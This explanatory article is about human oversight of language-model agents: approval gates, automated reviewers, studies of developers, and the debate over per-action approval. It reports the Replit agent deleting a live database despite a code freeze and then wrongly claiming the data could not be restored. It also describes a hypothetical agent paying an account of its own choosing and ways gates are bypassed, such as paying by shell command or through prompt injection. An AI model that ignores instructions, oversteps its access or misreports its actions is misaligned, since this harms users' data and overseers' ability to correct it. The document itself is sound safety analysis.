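# Human-in-the-loop oversight of language-model agents: how it works, how it is tested, and how it relates to safety and compliance

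## What a human in the loop does in a language-model agent

Under human-in-the-loop oversight, an automated system cannot carry out a defined step until a person approves it. In software built on large language models, the program usually pauses before an action such as deleting a file, sending an email or moving money, and waits for someone to approve or refuse it.

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human's job was to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, people provide labels and feedback used in training. Someone who approves an AI system's actions today may be doing all three at once.

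Many products now pause in this way, but people disagree about what the pause is for. Some hold that people must decide consequential actions themselves. Others would let other software handle routine approvals and leave the hard cases to people. A third view is that having a responsible human is a legal duty, however often that person makes mistakes.

### The agent and its loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a payment system or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A tool call is a request to act on something outside the model.

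Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the model from its harness and its environment. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies the prompt, lists the available tools, stores memory, holds passwords and runs the model's tool calls. The environment is whatever those calls change, such as a disposable test database or a live bank account. They also include the person or institution that delegates the task, because the authority to act comes from that delegator.

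The harness sends the model the goal, descriptions of the tools and a record of everything so far. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

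Only the harness accesses the bank account, so software can stop an action after the model outputs it and before the harness carries it out. Every result also goes back into the model's input, including web pages and emails that strangers wrote. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent will follow them.

### An approval gate, step by step

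Suppose a small company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent opens an email and extracts the details from the attached file. The model then outputs a call to a tool named "pay invoice", with an amount of 4,800 euros, a printing firm as the payee, and an account number. An approval gate is software that holds such a call until someone approves or refuses it.

Before running a tool call, the harness checks it against a policy. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents a toolkit in which a developer can either make every call to a tool wait for approval or write a function that decides case by case from the call's arguments. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the same choice in its widely used framework for building agents. A company could therefore let payments under 500 euros through and hold the rest. LangChain presents this as a way to show reviewers only the actions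 that need a decision, but it also means that whoever set the limit approved every smaller payment in advance.

If the rule applies, the harness holds the call and saves the state of the run, including the pending call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* stresses that the later decision resumes the same run rather than starting a new one. The server can shut down in the meantime. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, written for developers on its cloud platform, says a wait can last for months.

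The reviewer sees a permission prompt, which can contain very little information. OpenAI's sample program prints one line with the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, and asks for a yes or no. For the invoice, that line would contain the payee, the amount and the account number. Unless the developer had added them, it would not include the original email, the account that the printing firm used last year, or the fact that the company paid the same invoice on Tuesday. If a fraudster had forged the attachment, the prompt would accurately show the fraudster's account number, and nothing in it would look wrong.

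LangChain lets developers write the description reviewers see for each tool. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises giving the reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to evaluate it. This guidance leaves open how much context a clerk approving payments would need. One approval can also cover several actions, such as a sequence of mouse movements and clicks when an agent operates a computer through OpenAI's toolkit.

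**The decision.** Approving and refusing are the obvious answers, and each has a variant that can go wrong:

- A reviewer can edit the call, for example to correct the amount. LangChain recommends small edits, because a large one may lead the model to reconsider and call the tool again. With payments, that could mean paying twice.
- A refusal goes back to the model as text, and the run continues. The model may next propose a different payment, or the same one with different arguments.
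- LangChain has a separate "respond" option for tools that put a question to the user. A reviewer should not use it to refuse, since the model receives the reply as a successful result and could carry on as though the company had paid.
- OpenAI's toolkit has an "always approve" option, which covers the same tool for the rest of the run. A clerk who chooses it on a small invoice has also approved the large one that comes after it.

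If nobody responds to the approval request in Cloudflare's expense example, the software sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24, and stops after seven days with an error instead of a payment. OpenAI likewise advises developers to "fail closed", so that a missing response counts as a refusal.

**Execution.** Once the clerk approves, the harness resumes the run and makes the payment. Mistakes in the gate show up at this stage. LangChain's conditional rule runs again when the run resumes, and if the result is different, the tool runs even if the reviewer refused the call. For example, a rule might hold only payments proposed outside office hours. If the agent proposes a payment at 11 p.m. and the clerk refuses it at 9 a.m., the second check takes place during office hours, so the payment goes out despite the refusal. LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers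 to write rules that always give the same result for the same call.

The log in Cloudflare's example stores who approved the expense, when, and what reason they gave. OpenAI recommends recording the outcome of the action as well as the decision. A payment can still fail at the bank after a clerk approves it.

This sequence does not require a human, so whether one is in the loop depends on what the developer connects to the pause. OpenAI's guide to guardrails includes a short example in which the code reports that a call needs approval and then approves it on the next line without asking anyone. The example is only a demonstration, but the gate would work the same way if a clerk, a fixed policy or another model made the decision.

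### In the loop and on the loop

With the gate in place, the company's clerk is in the loop, and the agent pays nothing above 500 euros while the clerk is on holiday. If the company replaces the gate with a live view of outgoing payments and a stop button, the arrangement becomes human-on-the-loop. The agent then proceeds by itself unless the clerk interrupts, so payments of any size go through while the clerk is away.

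The two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. With an approval gate, the agent waits, so inattention causes delay, although the gate gives no protection against a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading. When the person only watches, the agent proceeds unless they intervene. Watching involves less waiting and works tolerably for actions that unfold slowly or that someone can reverse, but it works badly for a transfer that completes in seconds. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and their warning applies most strongly to watching.

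Most agents take some actions on their own and wait for a person's approval before others. In one of LangChain's examples, the agent reads data without pausing but waits for approval before writing a file or running a database command.

### What developers do in practice

Product guides describe what the software permits, while *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes what people do with it. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents in their jobs, 12 of them daily. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place in July and August 2025. The researchers sorted the answers into four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards. They acknowledge that this order partly reflects their questions, which asked what people did before,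 during and after the agent worked.

Control in advance covers everything a developer sets up before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, another maintained a file of standing instructions and called it "the most important asset", and a third left the default settings alone. At this stage people can see their own settings and project, but not how the model will use them. "Sometimes [the agent] follows your instructions," one participant said, and sometimes it goes off on a tangent. One participant had no say in the agent's setup or, as far as they knew, in the choice of model, because another team had handled both.

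In joint planning, the developer and agent draft a plan together, often over several rounds, and the developer breaks the work into small pieces. The plan is appealing because it is readable, but the developer cannot see whether the agent will follow it. One participant saw an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one elsewhere hours later. Participants also struggled to tell how much they had left unsaid. They over-explained simple things (one kept specifying the programming language, though it seemed obvious) and still left gaps when explaining complicated ones.

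Most participants never looked closely at what the agent was doing while it worked, though they had access to its action logs and reasoning traces, the text a model generates as it works towards its next step. The traces were of uncertain value. One developer estimated that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, yet stated with full confidence. Participants relied instead on crude signs of trouble, such as a run taking too long. Correcting the agent partway through a run often failed, and one participant had given up trying and instead stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again.

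Participants discussed review after the agent finishes more than anything else. At this stage the person can see the finished code, a comparison with the old version and the test results, but the reasons behind the code are much harder to recover. Participants found it slow to read code they had not written, and each correction meant reading everything again, because the agent might have changed something unrelated. Some did so anyway, including a developer on part of a larger system who said, "I read every single line." Others skimmed, trusted that the agent had followed its plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. When working in areas they did not know well, several just trusted the agent, and one had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

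The interviewees were a small and unusual group. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all of them were heavy users. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that live monitoring may have been scarce because participants gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to watch. Live monitoring could be more common with longer tasks. The study also relied on participants' own accounts of what they did and did not measure how many errors they missed.

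Still, Mitchell and colleagues recommend the form of oversight that these developers practised least. They argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors, so people have to assess its actions while it runs. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. Timing matters more for an agent that pays invoices than for one that writes code. A developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it, but a clerk who reviews yesterday's payments can only try to get the money back.

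The approval gate is not listed among the four forms, but it combines elements of them. Someone writes the rule in advance, and someone answers the prompt during the run, looking only at a single paused call and not at the activity around it. This narrow view makes the reviewer's job feasible, but it also lets the forged invoice through.

### A rule in software and a rule in the instructions

A control set in advance, such as a list of forbidden deletions, may be a setting that the harness enforces or a sentence in the prompt, and the two look alike to a user. An incident at Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing them to an agent, shows why the difference matters.

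In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit when the agent deleted his live database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports the loss of 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. His screenshots and SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) also show a directive for the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The directive described an approval gate, but no software enforced it.

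The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, describes it as a protective measure that the system was under, which could suggest a technical setting. But SaaStr's first-hand account says that enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit's platform at the time. Lemkin repeated the instruction, eleven times in capital letters, and the agent kept changing code. The application used a single database for both experiments and live customer data, and the agent had direct access to it, so only the instruction protected the data.

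Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". The two parties with direct knowledge therefore agree on the deletion and on the missing separation. Press reports repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but this does not establish why it deleted the data. The model generated that text when Lemkin questioned it, and the same agent also stated incorrectly that he could not restore the data. Lemkin did restore it, and The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described the rollback feature.

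An instruction in the model's input makes some outputs less likely, but if the model produces a forbidden command anyway, the harness will run it. A rule in the harness applies after the model has produced its output, and it works the same way whatever caused that output, including error, prompt injection or losing track of a long conversation.

Replit's repair moved the rule into the agent's permissions and backed it with user approval. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now works on a development database, cannot modify the production database, and reads live data only through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that might remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

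The gate still depends on the person paying attention. Replit warns that a user who renames a table but does not confirm the rename when prompted will lose the table's data. SaaStr praised the changes but doubted that the new planning-only mode would enforce a freeze.

Software rules cover only the cases that someone anticipated. If the company's invoice agent also has a shell and the bank's password, it can pay a supplier by typed command without triggering a gate on the "pay invoice" tool. OpenAI similarly warns that its automatic input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. It advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the effect.

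### The other safeguards

Human oversight almost never works alone. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm by an agent, and an approval gate usually stands among several:

- Alignment training shapes the model itself, before anyone deploys it, so that it tends to do what its developers and users intend and to decline harmful requests. It affects every output and guarantees none of them.
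- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. Inside one, a destructive command destroys only what the sandbox contains.
- Permission rules allow or forbid particular actions outright, as Replit's ban on changing production data does. They need no judgement at the time of the action.
- An automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. OpenAI suggests a separate policy component or reviewer for sensitive cybersecurity actions, with ambiguous or high-risk ones going on to a human.

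Backups and rollback are more for recovery than prevention, but they change what instructions, gates and sandboxes have to achieve. Lemkin's data survived because of a rollback, after the instruction had failed and there was no gate or sandbox to block the agent.

### Alignment, safety and compliance

People give different reasons for putting a human in the loop, often in the same sentence. Cloudflare lists compliance, safety, quality and trust. Mitchell and colleagues name preventing harm, ethical priorities and legal compliance. Three questions in particular are often confused, and an approval gate bears on each differently.

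Alignment is about whether the agent is trying to do what the people who deployed it want. Safety is about whether harm happens or something prevents it. Compliance requires an organisation to meet its duties and be able to show that it did. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, is one source of such duties.

In the invoice example, alignment, safety and compliance can fail separately. Suppose the agent pays the forged invoice after the clerk approves it. The agent was trying to do its job, so its aims were sound, but safety failed because the company lost 4,800 euros. The log contains a name, a time and a reason, so if the company's duty was to have a responsible employee approve each large payment, it has met that duty and can prove it. Now suppose a fault in training leads the agent to try to send money to an account of its own choosing, and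 a permission rule blocks the payment because the payee is not on an approved list. Nobody loses anything, but the agent's aims were wrong, and the company may never find out if no one reads the record of blocked calls. Finally, suppose the agent correctly pays a genuine invoice while the logging software is down. There is no harm or misalignment, but the company cannot show an auditor that anybody approved the payment.

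The Replit case fits this scheme only in part. The deletion was clearly a safety failure, but it provides little evidence about alignment, because the only account of why the agent ran the command came from the agent. Nobody has described a legal duty that the deletion breached.

Questions about safety, compliance and the agent's aims each need different evidence. For safety, the useful figures are the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions the reviewer wrongly stops. For compliance, an auditor wants rules, names and records. Learning about the agent's aims requires studying what it attempts, including actions that a gate or sandbox blocks. A log with 10,000 approvals and no refusals would satisfy many auditors, but it is ambiguous evidence of safety because the agent may have made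 no errors or the reviewer may have approved every action without reading it.

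## The case for keeping people in charge of consequential actions

People who hold this view want a person to decide actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as large payments, deletions and the release of private data. They accept that the agent can take other actions without approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) defend this view in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, arguing that only the user knows what the user wants. Mitchell and colleagues add that current designs wear down the attention and skill that oversight depends on, so developers and employers have to redesign the job around the person doing it.

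### Only the user knows what the user wants

Suppose the company in the invoice example is in a dispute with the printing firm, and the owner has decided to withhold payment for now. The invoice is genuine and the account number is right, so nothing in the tool call looks suspicious. A model that has only the instruction to pay supplier invoices has no reason to refuse the payment, but a clerk who has heard about the dispute will refuse it.

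Wang and colleagues give five reasons why software cannot close this gap without people. The first is that prompts are imprecise. An automated reviewer usually checks an agent's actions against the user's request, but "fix this bug" leaves open which files the agent may change, and a request to follow the instructions in a file authorises whatever a stranger wrote there. Any error in the request carries over into every judgement based on it. This is a sound criticism of reviewers that check only against the prompt, but it does not show that someone has to approve each action, because the user could also clarify the request earlier. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start.

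The second reason is that some information is missing from the prompt. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on context in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Whether people granted a permission depended on the action's risk and scope, its fit with the task, their familiarity with the agent, and where the agent was running. They set stricter limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task, which is close to what this section means by "consequential".

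This seems to be the strongest of the five reasons. Wang and colleagues argue that better models will not weaken it, because no model can have information that nobody has given it. That is true of the owner's unspoken decision, but disputes also leave traces in emails, which an agent with access might find. A more capable model may also get better at recognizing when it lacks information and asking for it. The experiments measured task success when agents asked questions, so they are more direct evidence for asking people for information than for asking them for approval.

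The third reason is that an attacker who can plant text that misleads the agent may also be able to mislead a second model that reads the same text. A developer can restrict what the second model sees and decides, but Wang and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which judge models trained for a narrow job became much less accurate outside it. This weakness is real, but the argument also needs a comparison with people, which Wang and colleagues do not make. Their survey includes TaskShield, a research system that checks each step against the user's task and let only about 2% of attacks succeed. People can be deceived too, as the forged invoice shows. If people and models fall for different tricks, a company would do better to use both. Wang and colleagues want models to filter the clear cases and draft rules while people make the final decisions.

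### Rules that people write themselves

Their fourth reason is that people express their intent more reliably than a model can infer it. A rule that lets an agent read files only in the project folder is exact, and software can check it instantly. A model has to guess whether reading the computer's password file is relevant to fixing a web application.

But exact rules still miss cases nobody anticipated, as with the invoice agent that could pay by typed command. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on how software confines coding agents. In one, researchers collected real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found ways around most of the lists. Rules that name what the agent may do, like the project-folder rule, are less prone to this problem, but they tend to block more legitimate work.

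Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether ordinary users benefit from writing rules. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

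- Some participants approved or refused every action.
- For others, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped.
- The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

People who decided every action blocked 60% of the oversteps, people with the automated reviewer blocked 54%, and people who wrote rules blocked 40%. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between writing rules and deciding every action remained statistically reliable. The rules did badly mainly because most of them sent the decision back to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. People had approved 133 of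 the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group.

This is evidence against the claim that direct expression is reliable, though it is stronger evidence against written rules than against approval. Deciding every action worked best of the three, but users still allowed 40% of the actions that the tasks did not call for. Those approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people who decided every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have liked the idea. If users are the only ones who know what they want, it is hard to say that these users were wrong.

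A better check is whether outcomes match the preferences people stated before the task. Among those who decided every action, they matched about 75% of the time. That is a poor score for what Wang and colleagues call the only available "ground-truth oracle". The experiment was limited because nobody could lose real money or privacy, so participants may have approved actions more freely than they would with their own accounts. Yan also recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment.

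### What the adoption counts show

The fifth and last reason is industry practice. Wang and colleagues examined 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026, and sorted the safeguards by what a person has to do.

| What the person does | Papers (of 59) | Production systems (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the scope: which files, networks and tools the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
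| Approves or refuses actions during the run | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Writes policies on what the agent may do | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Labels data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing extra: software infers intent from the request or past behaviour | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Companies and open-source groups built these systems independently, and all of them relied on human decisions in some form rather than on automated inference of intent. Wang and colleagues call this a natural experiment.

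The counts show which features developers ship, and developers may ship a feature for reasons unrelated to how much harm it prevents. An approval prompt, for example, is easy to build and moves responsibility to the user. The survey's argument that zero adoption is evidence against inferring intent would also count against a design the survey recommends. In risk-adaptive approval, software estimates the risk of each action and asks a person only about the dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues regard one such design, RTBAS, as having the strongest published result of any approval method, because in controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. By their account, none of the 21 systems had adopted it.

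A product can also include a feature that does very little. Wang and colleagues counted five of the 14 production policy layers as plain-language instructions that only the agent interprets, which they compare to asking the agent to promise to behave. The code freeze that Replit's agent ignored was an instruction of this kind.

Offering approval prompts does not ensure that users make informed decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompting, when approving each action could have meant hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These figures cannot give a failure rate, because people do not file reports about approvals that worked.

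Wang and colleagues also claim that no deployed system trusts a model alone to determine whether an action is safe. Their method could not have established this, because they looked for mechanisms involving a person, excluded purely automated defences, and relied on public documentation. Even so, their appendix records that CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, includes a model that judges outputs.

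The claim also became outdated quickly. The survey closed in April 2026, and by the 29th of that month Mitchell and colleagues had read Anthropic's description of an automatic mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, which they cite. By August, Yan was describing automated review as an existing feature of deployed coding agents. These products still use sandboxes and fixed rules, so the weaker claim that developers rarely make a model's judgement the only safeguard may still hold. But a model can now allow an action that no person sees, and each product that works this way weakens the argument from adoption.

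### From automated plants to agents

A person can know exactly what they want and still be unable to check whether an agent is doing it. Mitchell and colleagues take this problem from research on industrial automation, particularly Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, so even an experienced operator may have lost it after years of watching. It also requires an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that understanding, but someone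 who has to step in suddenly doesn't have time to do so.

People also have trouble monitoring machines. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check decisions that a company gave to a machine because the machine makes them better than a person does.

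She also worried that, although the first automated plants could rely on the skills of former manual operators, later operators would have no chance to learn those skills. Her last irony was that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents, using the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare options and solve problems, so they lose practice and, with it, the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work. They also develop approval fatigue, a decline in attention as approval requests accumulate. Together, these effects leave reviewers least prepared for the rare, unfamiliar cases where a review would matter most.

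Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train agents or measure how well they work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next approval easier still. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers treat an approval as proof that an action was correct. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a potential failure and do not measure it.

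The comparison with industrial plants is imperfect. An approval gate pauses the agent, so a reviewer can take time that a pilot does not have. Bainbridge's operator also had too little to look at, while a developer reviewing dozens of prompts has too much. Both may stop paying attention, but extra signals that help a bored operator would further overload the developer.

The evidence that overseers of agents lose skill is also limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite a review of research on students who over-relied on AI dialogue systems, a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' complaints about their own attention. Salerno and colleagues summarise work by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better at initial tasks but understood the code less well. These findings concern people who use AI to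 do their work. They make it likely that reviewers lose skill too, but they do not show that reviewers catch fewer errors after a year of overseeing an agent. Loss of skill also needs a different remedy from fatigue, since a break does not restore it.

### Remedies and where they come from

Mitchell and colleagues divide the work between the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers can add friction, meaning small, deliberate obstacles that make a reviewer think. For example, a reviewer might have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind. In the invoice example, a clerk who had to look up the firm's account number before seeing the agent's proposed payment would probably have noticed the forgery.

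Developers can also build displays that restore a reviewer's awareness of what the agent is doing. In batch review, for example, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes at once, so the reviewer can judge related actions together instead of one command at a time.

For employers, the proposals concern the job itself:

- Training would teach people what errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to notice that their own attention is slipping.
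- Rotation would move people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and enforced breaks would limit long sessions.
- Regular practice without AI would preserve the skill that reviewing requires.
- Employers would drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and would not let someone review work whose approval benefits them.

Most of these ideas come from other settings. Support for rotation includes 1996 experiments on people monitoring automated systems, tracking how often reviewers disagree comes from research on alert fatigue in clinics, and the reflective questions come partly from a study of search with generative AI. Practice without assistance goes back at least to Bainbridge, who suggested that operators take manual control briefly each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues propose two new checks: whether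 reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

Few tests have been done on agents, and their results are mixed. One recommended remedy is to limit what an agent may do without approval, but such limits weakened protection in the version Yan tested, where users wrote the rules. Salerno and colleagues report that 48 participants in a study by Zhou and colleagues preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way rather than only at the end. This preference is weak evidence because people may dislike designs that reduce their over-reliance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They describe no experiment in which training, rotation or practice helped people overseeing agents catch a larger share of problems.

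Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice them, and ordering a break or retraining when they do not. Bainbridge, their main source, considered a similar idea but warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. An employer might avoid this by telling reviewers about each planted error afterwards, so that they do not blame the agent for it. Measuring reviewers this closely is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and a manager could use the results against the reviewers they are meant to help.

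### Whether friction gives up the time saved

An obvious objection to friction is that people use agents largely to save time. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided all 18 actions themselves took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action, while those with the automated reviewer took 120 seconds in total. Eight seconds is too short for the kind of review that Mitchell and colleagues want. But even if the clerk spent three minutes checking an account number, the delay would matter much less than losing 4,800 euros.

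Coding is harder because a single task can trigger dozens of prompts, according to Wang and colleagues. Slowing users down at every prompt would backfire, since they would switch the prompts off, as they had in many of the misuse reports. It is better to remove most of the prompts and add friction only to the few that remain. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced its prompts by 84%. Users can then focus on actions that affect things outside the sandbox, although someone has to configure the sandbox correctly.

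The savings may also be smaller than they look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that productivity studies count the effort of supervising an agent as well as its output. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues in which code changes written partly by AI were merged faster than human-only changes and received fewer recorded reviews and comments. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from less checking. There is also evidence of real gains. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a lasting increase in the number of changes merged by developers who adopted coding agents, though this measure also leaves out the effort of supervision.

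None of this fully answers the objection when consequential actions make up most of the job. A firm whose agent decides thousands of refunds a day cannot have someone review each one for three minutes without hiring a large staff. Otherwise, it would have to review most of them less closely, and the practical dispute would then be over where to set the limit.

### What would count against this view

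Supporters of this view expect today's approval prompts to work badly, so bad results from those prompts do not refute it. But they can blame any failure on poor design, which makes the view too easy to defend. A fair test would use the designs they recommend. *From Delegation to Action Approval* offers two hypotheses that researchers could check: that showing an action's effects in advance leads to better decisions, and that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. If clear previews, few prompts and rested reviewers did not improve the catch rate, the case for redesigning the reviewer's job would be much weaker.

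The claim about skill would be weaker if a study followed reviewers of agents for a year or more and found no decline in the errors they caught. The study would need to compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand, because agents and their errors will change over the same period.

Researchers can also test the claim that only the user knows what the user wants. Wang and colleagues cite AutoPermissions, a system that predicted users' approval decisions with about 85% accuracy. Predicting a careless click is of little use, so a model's predictions should be compared with decisions that people make after careful thought. If a model matched those as often as people match their own decisions on a second look, including in cases like the unspoken dispute with the printing firm, there would be much less reason to ask the person. The same would be true if attackers found the model harder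 to fool than a clerk who sees the same forged invoice.

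## The case for giving routine approvals to an automated reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell coding agents, argue that an automated reviewer should take over most approvals. A person would review the agent's plan and handle exceptions, while a separate model would check the individual actions in between. They claim that people who face dozens of prompts a day stop reading them. If so, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is someone who clicks "approve" by habit or has switched the prompts off. This argument does not require the model to know better than users what they want.

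### What people do with prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic infers that many people approve prompts by reflex but do examine plans.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and that rate doesn't show that it is inattentive. A better test is whether people approve a dangerous command, as most of the 1,053 paid testers did in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned.

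The 39% figure is also ambiguous. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure suggests that people engage with plans, but not that they spot dangerous ones. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it, as the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues knew. A person or an automated reviewer therefore still has to check the agent's actions.

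Users' settings are stronger evidence, because people who want to read approval prompts have little reason to write rules that suppress them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

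*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". It argues that frequent prompts make people less safe by driving them towards settings like these. A fair comparison of human and automated review therefore has to include the people who stopped answering prompts. Participants in Yan's experiment blocked most of the oversteps when they decided every action, but they had only 18 decisions to make.

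### More freedom and more interruptions

People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

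Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. In the terms used earlier, these users move from being in the loop to being on it. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards manual approval. A person who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and describes experienced users as granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

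Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. The rise from 5% to 9% shows that experienced users remain involved, but not that they catch what an approval prompt would have caught.

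The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude also made these classifications. It sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement estimates as upper bounds.

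The 0.8% figure supports dividing the work between people and software. If so few actions are irreversible, a company could send all of them to a person without prompting that person often, provided its software can identify them. The figure could also support having people decide all consequential actions, since there may be few enough for them to manage.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The study gives some support to the argument against requiring approval for every action, since it shows users abandoning step-by-step approval as they gain experience. But it did not measure whether their new habits led to more or less harm.

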